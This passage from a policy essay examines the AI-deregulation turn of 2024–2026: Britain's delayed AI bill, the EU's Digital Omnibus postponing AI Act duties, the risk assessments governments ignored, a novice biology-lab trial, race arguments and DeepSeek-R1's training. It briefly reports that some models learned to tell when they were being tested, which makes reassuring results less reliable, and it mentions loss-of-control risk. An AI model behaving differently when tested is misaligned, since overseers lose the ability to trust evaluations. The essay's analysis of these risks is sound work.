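High counts can also mislead. Clifford used "safety" more than a dozen times in a plan about growth, often only because it was part of the institute's name. If he had written the plan a month later, after the institute was renamed, the count would have been lower even if his recommendations were the same. The word also means different things to different people. Kraus quotes the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship around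 race and gender. A diplomat who wanted the United States to sign in 2025 had good reason to use another word for the same concern.

Comparing the risks that each document names is a better test than counting words, and it gives Kraus's case more support. The G7's 2025 statement does not mention deepfakes or biological weapons under any name. In 2018, four years before ChatGPT, G7 leaders were already encouraging companies to address safety, security, bias and misuse. Kraus describes the G7 as having come full circle to its early enthusiasm for AI, but by this measure it paid less attention to risk in 2025 than it had in 2018.

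The evidence from NATO is more ambiguous. The alliance included a section on AI misuse in its revised 2024 strategy. In 2025 it published the summary of a plan to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, arguing that rapid adoption had to involve "some acquisition and procedural risks". Kraus read this as greater tolerance for the risks of new technologies, including AI. But the phrase refers to the risks of buying equipment quickly, such as wasted money or a failed project, so it only weakly supports that reading. The Munich Security Conference is a clearer case. AI companies signed a pledge there in 2024 to limit AI's risks to elections. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

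By October 2026 British ministers were speaking of both safety and security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a speech titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. Ministers had been hesitating for more than two years over whether to legislate on either.

### The British AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, ministers promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful AI models but listed no AI bill for that session. Six months later, in reply to Clifford, DSIT promised to consult in spring 2025 on a law against "critical risks" from the next generation of models. It also intended to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in an act of Parliament.

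The consultation had not begun by the end of spring 2025. In June the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a more comprehensive bill, covering copyright as well as safety, in the next parliamentary session. In August Kraus noted that Britain was still delaying AI legislation even though it had gone ahead with its opportunities plan.

Pressure grew in September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law with duties proportionate to each system's risks. Narayan resisted, telling an event at the Labour conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans and might escape their control. He said the country lacked the power and data centres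 to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may bring a civil lawsuit against a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but no law forbids the training as such. Copyright also offers little protection against a model trained abroad. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain, it had to drop its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. It was also odd for a minister in this government to offer copyright as a safeguard, because 21 months earlier, in January 2025, Clifford had complained that uncertainty over copyright was holding back British AI and needed urgent reform.

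In mid-October the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies were. If Parliament passed it, Britain could gain legal power over frontier developers without an AI bill.

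The government continued to wait on the bill. Replying to the human rights committee on 20 November, ministers emphasised the role of existing regulators. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ten days later, alongside his appeal for human control of AI, Andy Burnham told senior MPs that international principles should come first. He hoped for agreement at a G20 summit in November 2027. He conceded that the cyber bill did not fully address the problem, but gave no timetable for a law that would.

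On 6 December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported his reasoning that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to their technology if it made such a rule alone. Constantin (2026) reported the same warning in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

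Reynolds's fear is plausible, because a company can decline to sell in a market of Britain's size. But the October clause is hard to reconcile with that fear, since a foreign developer might also stay away from a country whose ministers can inspect it at their discretion. Avoiding legislation does not guarantee access either. Britain had no frontier AI law in June 2026, when the American government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5.

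## What the European Union changed in its rules

The European Union had more to undo than Britain or the United States because it had passed a binding law. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha wrote in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages over the next three years. In July 2026 European lawmakers postponed many of those duties but left those on developers of the most powerful models almost unchanged.

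### The AI Act and its original timetable

Most of the Act regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring. It classes other systems as "high-risk", either because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, policing or running critical infrastructure, or because they are a safety component in a product such as a toy or medical device. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, make human oversight possible and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. Lighter rules require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The Act sets no specific duties for systems such as spam filters.

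These tiers suit tools with a known purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might never be used in a recruitment tool or a toy. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not deal with such models separately. National governments and the European Parliament added a chapter on them during negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025).

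Under that chapter, developers of general-purpose models must generally document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole across the EU. Lawmakers presumed this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, one-tenth of Joe Biden's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers outside the EU have the same duties if they put their models on the European market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

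The Commission alone enforces this chapter, through a department called the AI Office. The Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, a power that neither Biden's officials nor the British institute ever had.

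The bans applied from February 2025. Duties for new general-purpose models followed in August 2025, though developers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026. The high-risk duties were due to begin that same month for Annex III uses, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

### What Draghi measured

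A month after the Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on why Europe was falling behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had requested it, and European leaders later cited it as a reason to loosen the Act.

In *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), Draghi found that output per hour worked in the EU had risen from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fallen below 80%. He attributed about 70% of the gap in income per person to lower productivity, which he blamed mainly on Europe's failure to profit from the internet, both by creating technology companies and by using their products. Outside the main digital sectors, European and American productivity grew at similar rates between 2000 and 2019. He feared that Europe would repeat the failure with AI,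 because 61% of the world's funding for AI start-ups went to American companies and 6% to European ones.

He listed regulation as one cause, along with a fragmented single market, scarce venture capital, weak links between universities and business, and too little spending on radical innovation. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that compliance has high fixed costs, which large and often foreign companies can bear more easily than young European ones.

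Draghi used the AI Act in that argument as an example of precautionary law. He objected that it puts extra requirements on models above a compute threshold that some leading models had already passed, but he gave no estimate of what those requirements cost. The example also fits his argument poorly, because companies that train models above the threshold are rarely small. Draghi himself wrote that training a next-generation model could soon cost $1 billion, which is far more than most documentation and testing would cost.

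Draghi's productivity figures cannot show any effect of the AI Act either, because the gap with the United States opened in the mid-1990s and the Act's first duties applied five months after he published. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he made a more modest claim in the report's detailed volume, warning that the complexity and possible overlaps of AI rules "could undermine" European work on AI. This is a reasonable forecast, but he had not measured any such effect. He also recommended a thorough assessment of how digital regulation affects small companies, which suggests he did not think the existing evidence was enough.

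The best-known figure in this debate concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law older than the AI Act. In a speech in September 2025, Draghi cited research finding that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones, as Euronews (2025) reported. Data is only one of a company's costs, so its products would not become 20% more expensive. In the same speech, Draghi asked for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules. The figure may support reform of the GDPR, but it doesn't measure the cost of testing a frontier model or a recruitment tool under the AI Act.

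The evidence that the laws overlap is better. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) gave the example of a company that handles personal data, makes connected devices and supplies a general-purpose model. It could have to comply with the GDPR, a cybersecurity law and the AI Act, each with its own deadlines, reporting procedures and authorities. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, concluded that each law was well targeted but that the combination was significantly complex. Draghi's remedy, as quoted in IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, was to simplify the GDPR and remove its overlaps with the AI Act. The overlap is a reason to join up procedures, but it supports postponing duties only where companies cannot yet meet them.

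### From the Compass to the Omnibus

On 29 January 2025, von der Leyen presented the Competitiveness Compass, a plan based on Draghi's diagnosis. The Commission promised to reduce companies' administrative burden by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones. It also promised to help industry adopt AI and to build more computing capacity. The Compass made simplification an official aim across the Commission's work, but it did not change any law.

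Two weeks later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI liability directive, which it had proposed in 2022. It said it saw no prospect of agreement among lawmakers. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue, by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault caused the output that did the harm. Without that presumption, a victim may have to prove what happened inside a system that even its developer cannot explain. The directive had never become law, so its withdrawal took away no existing rights. Some routes to compensation remain, including a separate law on defective products that also covers software, which EU countries must apply from 9 December 2026.

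By mid-2025, European governments and companies were calling for a delay to the AI Act. Sweden's prime minister wanted to pause its rollout, as Kraus noted. In July the chief executives of 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and the French AI developer Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause, according to PYMNTS.

The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. For the AI Act, it proposed that the high-risk duties begin once technical standards and other support were ready, or on fixed dates at the latest. Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates only. They also rejected some of the looser parts of the proposal, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Suppliers who decide that a system on the sensitive list is not high-risk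 must still enter it in a public database, although the form is shorter. Companies that want to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to correct bias must still show that this is strictly necessary.

Parliament approved the result on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

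| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
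| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The sixteen-month delay increases the number of private systems that may never come under the rules, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Under the original timetable, a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale, but now its supplier can go on selling the same design indefinitely without meeting them. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

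Lawmakers also reduced some duties permanently. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery almost entirely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law, which the Commission must update with equivalent safety requirements by August 2028. The new ban on sexual images, by contrast, tightened the rules. It covers tools built to produce such images, and general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and the supplier has not taken reasonable precautions.

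### The rules for general-purpose models

The Omnibus did not change the testing, incident-reporting or security duties for models with systemic risk. To show how they comply, developers of these models can use a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security applies to those with systemic risk. That chapter directs developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and to assess four dangers in particular: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

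Much of this resembles what companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but a developer that rejects the code must still comply with the law in another way. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Signing the code does not prove compliance either. Only formal European standards create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models, the European Parliamentary Research Service noted. The Omnibus made one small change here, removing the Commission's option to approve the code through a legal act that would have made it valid across the EU. The EU said it removed the option because codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission must still judge whether the code is adequate and publish its assessment.

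The Commission's power to fine model developers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The original Act had already let the AI Office supervise a product built on a general-purpose model if the same company developed both, such as an OpenAI chatbot running on an OpenAI model. Under the Omnibus, this authority is exclusive, with exceptions for areas such as policing, border control and critical infrastructure. The Omnibus also extends the authority to cases where two companies in the same group develop the model and the product, and to AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Lawmakers also spelled out the office's powers over these products, which include entering business premises in the EU, copying records, ordering access to a system and imposing daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

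### Simplification or deregulation?

The official argument for the Omnibus is that companies could not comply with requirements that nobody had yet explained in technical detail, and the record largely supports this. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025, and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The European Union maintained that the changes would not reduce protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

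Until December 2027, people rejected by a faulty recruitment system will have less protection than lawmakers promised in 2024, and the exemption for older systems makes part of that loss permanent. The European Union also weakened the duty on staff training, which it justified by the burden on smaller companies rather than by missing standards. Economists at Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, called the wider programme a push for digital deregulation.

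Critics who wanted a looser law were also disappointed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". In her view, the EU had only given itself more time. This is close to the truth for most high-risk rules, since the requirements remain and will apply in full to new systems unless lawmakers postpone them again. Moving machinery into one law can fairly be called "simplification", but "temporary deregulation" is a more accurate term for the high-risk delay, which had a good practical reason.

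The United States pressed the EU to loosen its rules, but the effect of that pressure is hard to separate from European demand for the same changes. Donald Trump's administration lobbied against implementation of the AI Act, Kraus reported in August 2025, and threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules such as taxes on online services. When it renamed the American safety institute, it assigned the new body to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The Commission announced the withdrawal of the liability directive on 11 February 2025, the same day that JD Vance criticised European rules in Paris. The timing is weak evidence of American influence, because France had questioned the directive well before Trump's election and had opposed binding rules on general-purpose models in 2023.

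The text of the Omnibus looks more like an answer to complaints from European industry than to pressure from Washington. Most of the leading developers of general-purpose AI are American, so a law written mainly to satisfy Washington would probably have weakened their duties first. European lawmakers instead kept those duties and gave the AI Office more power over the same companies. They delayed the rules that Siemens and Philips had also wanted to delay. American pressure may still have made postponement more attractive, or may yet discourage the Commission from imposing fines.

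### Duties relevant to catastrophic risk

The EU weakened few of the duties that bear directly on catastrophic risk. A developer whose model could help make a biological weapon or escape human control must still look for those dangers and reduce them. The largest loss among the existing rules is a delay for critical infrastructure. AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas or water supply is on the Annex III list, so its suppliers have until December 2027 to meet the requirements for human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. A failure or attack there could harm many people at once, even if the AI is far less capable than frontier models. Other EU laws on infrastructure and cybersecurity still apply, but they only partly make up for the delay.

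The harm from losing the liability directive is more speculative. Fear of lawsuits can make a company more careful, but it is a weak deterrent against a disaster too large for any company to pay for. The directive would have mattered more for smaller failures, and might have brought evidence about them into court before a worse one happened.

The effect of the surviving duties depends on the AI Office. The office needs specialists to judge developers' tests for biological or cyber risk, and the developers want to hire the same people. The Omnibus requires that the office have adequate resources, but subject to the EU's normal budget process, so it does not guarantee a specific budget or number of staff.

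## Which risk assessments governments used

The best-known documents behind the turn barely address how large the risks of AI are. They mostly argue that AI will bring growth and power, and that rules would get in the way. Several risk assessments were available at the time, but the documents do not cite them.

### What the documents cite

In Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Donald Trump gave one reason for changing course, that some existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". He did not name a barrier, estimate how much harm it did or mention any evidence about risk. Executive orders rarely cite research, so this omission is weak evidence of what his advisers had read. But the order gives no reason to think that the dangers Joe Biden had listed in 2023 were smaller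 than Biden believed.

The AI Action Plan has 30 notes, and 24 of them cite laws, executive orders or presidential memoranda. The other six cite two budget office memoranda, an Energy Department page about permits, a speech by JD Vance and two publications from the standards agency NIST. One of the NIST publications is the risk framework that the administration wanted to edit, and the other is about detecting deepfakes. For its claim that onerous regulation would paralyse a promising technology, the White House cited Vance's speech in Paris, which contained no measurements. It gave no source for its warning that frontier models might soon create new national security risks. Trump's advisers therefore published no evidence of how large or small the risks were.

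Matt Clifford's British plan, published by DSIT, has 19 notes, mostly on skills, public procurement and the economic gains from AI, and none cites a risk assessment. Clifford wrote that experts "on balance, expect rapid progress to continue", but presented this as his own judgement, and he cited nothing for his view that underinvesting was the greater danger. The British government had already published two papers on frontier risks in 2023 and, in May 2024, an interim version of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments had commissioned at Bletchley.

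Mario Draghi criticised the AI Act on economic grounds. In the relevant chapter of *The future of European competitiveness*, he cited research on productivity, jobs, patents and start-ups. He did not dispute the dangers the Act addresses, and according to heise online, he considered its ambitions praiseworthy in principle.

The omission is most striking in Paris, because scientists had prepared the full International AI Safety Report for that summit and published it less than two weeks before. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention the report, although the signatories counted "science" among their main principles and reaffirmed a plan for a scientific panel on AI under the United Nations. Vance's speech did not cause the omission, because the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive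 and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated 7 February, before he spoke, with the same sentences on risk. But American diplomats may have influenced earlier drafts.

Citations show how governments justified a decision in public, which may differ from how they reached it. Ministers also see intelligence and unpublished test results, and British ministers had an institute producing such results. But a government with private evidence that the risks had fallen would have had good reason to say so, and none of these documents contains such a claim.

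### The argument for acceleration

No official wrote out the whole argument, but it can be put together from the plans and speeches:

1. Severe risks from AI are speculative, or governments can manage them as they appear.
2. Safety rules slow innovation.
3. A country that slows down hands the lead to its rivals.
4. Governments should therefore speed up AI and remove the rules that hold it back.

Governments emphasised different parts of the argument. Trump's advisers wrote mainly about rivals, Draghi about rules, and Clifford about the consequences of being unprepared. The conclusion also depends on an assumption none of them stated, that the benefit of staying ahead outweighs any risk the missing rules would have prevented. Someone could accept every other step and still want strict tests for the few models that might help make a biological weapon.

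### How speculative were the risks?

The best official support for waiting to restrict open-weight models came from the Biden administration. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA officials reviewed existing research and more than 300 public comments to assess the models' "marginal risk", meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks. They concluded that the evidence was not sufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out in future. They advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

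A year later Trump's advisers encouraged open-weight models without citing the NTIA. They followed its conclusion on restrictions, and their plan to have CAISI test frontier models resembles its advice on monitoring. But Trump had already ended the compulsory reports from developers, which was a strange choice if the problem is a lack of evidence, because the reports were one of the few ways officials could learn about a model before its release.

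The full International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, followed on 29 January 2025. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, notes that its 96 expert contributors included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the European Union and the United Nations. The experts reviewed published research and ran no new tests. They sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and wider effects such as unemployment and market concentration. They reported broad disagreement about how fast AI would improve and how serious the risks were. They also found that the best available safeguards had significant limitations, and that competition could push developers to make risk management a lower priority.

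Bengio's group reported that new models could write better instructions for making pathogens than people with doctorates, though it was uncertain how much this would help a novice in practice. The group also described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government may impose unnecessary measures if it acts on early evidence, or act too late if it waits for firm evidence. This dilemma is the main objection to dismissing a risk as speculative. A lack of proof does not show that a risk is low, though it is a good reason to prefer cheap and reversible measures.

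Some critics thought the assessment took the wrong approach to safety. Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems at Delft University of Technology, complained that it did not explain how its contributors chose which risks to list, and that it concentrated on technical fixes to models when accidents also depend on organisations and users. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that talk of existential risk had often drawn attention away from harms that AI companies were already causing. Neither was arguing for fewer rules, so governments that dropped both catastrophic risk and bias from their priorities could not claim these critics' support.

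In April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against alarm about AI in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They based their argument on the history of earlier technologies and made no new measurements of AI. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. They considered catastrophic loss of control highly speculative and preferred to defend against misuse where the harm occurs. For example, they would stop AI-written phishing emails by improving email filters, because a model usually cannot detect fraudulent intent from a request to write a single message.

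This supports the claim that risks are manageable, but defences at the point of harm work less well if a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The argument also depends on slow adoption, which governments were trying to speed up. Trump's advisers agreed that adoption was the bottleneck and recommended a "try-first" culture to remove it. They also predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", which is hard to reconcile with the view that society will have decades to adjust.

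Of the five documents, only the Action Plan came late enough to cite Narayanan and Kapoor, and only the Action Plan and the Paris statement could have cited the full International AI Safety Report. All five could have cited the NTIA's findings. On this record, officials did not rely on the sceptical case, but they agreed with the parts of it that required less of them. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to gather much more evidence about AI, for instance through incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

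### Novices in a real laboratory

In 2025 nobody had a good answer to the question Bengio's group had left open about novices and pathogens. Participants in most earlier public studies wrote plans, and the few laboratory studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

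For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone for four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They had objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were switched off.

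Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

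These results support people who thought the danger was exaggerated. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices using AI and 12% of the other novices would complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. The results also show why scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of two funders and had a representative on the advisory board, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the study's design.

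The trial still does not rule out a substantial effect. Because so few people in either group finished, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants also did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, which probably made success easier than it would be for an attacker. But they were novices with four hours of training in how to use AI, and a trained biologist might get more from the same model.

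The trial's timing also limits its result. Participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 only in August. In the DNA task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and wrong reagents. Better models and specialised tools reduce such errors, and Hong and colleagues pointed to biology systems released since the trial that already made fewer of them. Users are also becoming more skilled, and laboratory work more automated. The researchers warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what AI could do with additional tools. Because the trial tested beginners using mid-2025 models, it cannot settle how much a model such as Anthropic's Mythos could help in 2026.

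The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's group published in the same month as the trial, gave more reason for concern. It noted that several developers had released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. It also reported that some models had become better at telling when they were being tested, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. These findings do not contradict the trial, because failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists. But they weaken the claim that governments can manage risks as they appear, because doing so depends on tests that reveal those risks. TIME reported that the United States had declined to back the 2026 assessment.

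### Do rules slow innovation?

Compliance takes time and money. Draghi cited a comparison of 13 EU laws by the employers' group BusinessEurope, which found duplication across 169 requirements, including outright inconsistencies in 11% of cases. These inconsistencies should be removed, but they do not show whether a duty to test frontier models is worthwhile.

Draghi wrote in *The future of European competitiveness* that the EU had no common method for assessing the burden of its rules. By his account, the Commission had a method for its own proposals but applied it unevenly, and Parliament and the national governments had none for their amendments. Those amendments added the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which contains the duties he criticised.

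A year later, Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules "until we better understand the drawbacks", Euronews reported. He was by then less concerned about general-purpose models because he thought the code of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified their developers' responsibilities. He had earlier criticised EU laws for applying the precautionary principle to technology, and he was now applying it to regulation. Uncertainty about drawbacks can justify pausing either rules or deployment, but it does not show which pause would be the worse mistake.

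Many Democrats also believed that safety rules hurt innovation. In August 2024 eight Democratic members of Congress told California's governor that they were "very concerned" about what a bill on the largest AI models would do to the state's innovation economy. According to the AI Now Institute, the bill would have required baseline documentation and review for a very narrow class of models. The governor vetoed it, so its effect on innovation was never tested.

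The official plans contain evidence against a simple trade-off. The White House blamed slow adoption partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Clifford cited research as evidence that regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try products under supervision, had helped British financial start-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point about American legislation that encouraged online commerce by making clear that electronic signatures were valid.

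In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) went further, arguing that deregulation often slows innovation because companies hold back when they do not know what they are liable for. Much of the research he cited concerns environmental law, where one review found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small and that rules could encourage cleaner technology. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a duty to report a dangerous test result does not create a market in the way that emissions limits created demand for electric cars. The effect on innovation must also depend on the rule, since reporting a training run takes a little staff time, while waiting for official approval could delay a release for months.

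### The race and "mutually assured deregulation"

OpenAI and Google both promoted the claim about rivals. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House in March 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google told the same consultation that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies stood to gain from lighter rules, so there is reason to ask for better evidence, but that does not make them wrong. In Europe, Draghi worried about American companies as well as Chinese ones. Chinese AI start-ups attracted nearly three times as much funding as the EU's.

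Abiri called the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepted for the sake of argument that the race was real, and asked whether deregulation would deliver the promised security. He thought it would only if the speed gained produced a lasting lead, rules seriously slowed innovation, and the lead was worth more to national security than the safety given up for it.

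His strongest evidence suggests that a lead would not last. He cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Those figures, from Stanford University's AI Index, compare how often users preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, so they are weak evidence about military or scientific uses. But the White House assumed much the same in its Action Plan, which said that risks in American models were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would have "in the near future". If rivals soon catch up, a country that skips its safety tests gains a few months' advantage and then faces rivals with the same dangerous abilities.

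The title refers to what happens when every country reasons this way. If the United States and China each save three months by dropping the same tests, neither gains on the other, and both have models that nobody has checked. Abiri expected the damage to come first from cyberattacks and disinformation, later from wider access to biological weapons, and eventually from AI that people cannot control.

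Defenders of acceleration have good replies. Two countries may both be better off with tests, but either could still fear being the only one to keep them, and Abiri's example of shared danger does not remove that fear. To address it, he needs either his claim that good rules impose little burden or an agreement that each side can verify. A short lead may also be valuable, because a government that gets a powerful hacking model three months before its rivals can use the time to find and repair flaws in its own networks. Abiri also overstates his case when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the release of AI that nobody can control, since no assessment available to him could support that certainty.

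The reply about short leads only works if someone examines the new model before others have an equivalent. A government cannot repair the flaws a model can find unless it knows what the model can do, which requires testing and access. So even if the race is real and being ahead matters, the case for dropping the duty to tell officials about dangerous abilities is much weaker than the case for removing duplicate rules.

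## Whether DeepSeek-R1 caused the turn

The argument about rivals gained its best-known example in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best and had apparently cost far less to train. Governments had made most of their early decisions to favor speed over safety before this release, so it could not have caused them. But it gave officials a new argument for those decisions, and it probably influenced American policy on open-weight models.

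### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. The company published the model's weights but not its training data, so *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) does not count it as truly open source. R1 is a "reasoning" model, meaning it writes out long working before answering.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December. To teach V3 to reason, the company's researchers gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules scored each answer for correctness and format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of each adjustment depended on the answer's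 score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If only four of the 16 answers were right, each right one would count for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6, so the model learned more from a rare correct answer to a hard problem than from another correct answer to an easy one.

This method raised the model's score on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning. The resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, the researchers started with thousands of readable examples, repeated the process, added about 800,000 more examples and finished with a round that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

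### What it cost and how good it was

The famous cost figure, $5.576 million, is for V3. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said this excluded earlier research and the trial runs used to choose the model's design and data. Journalists often omitted these details. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, mentioned the missing research costs but attributed the figure to R1. A later version of the R1 paper, which includes test results from April 2025, put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only chip time.

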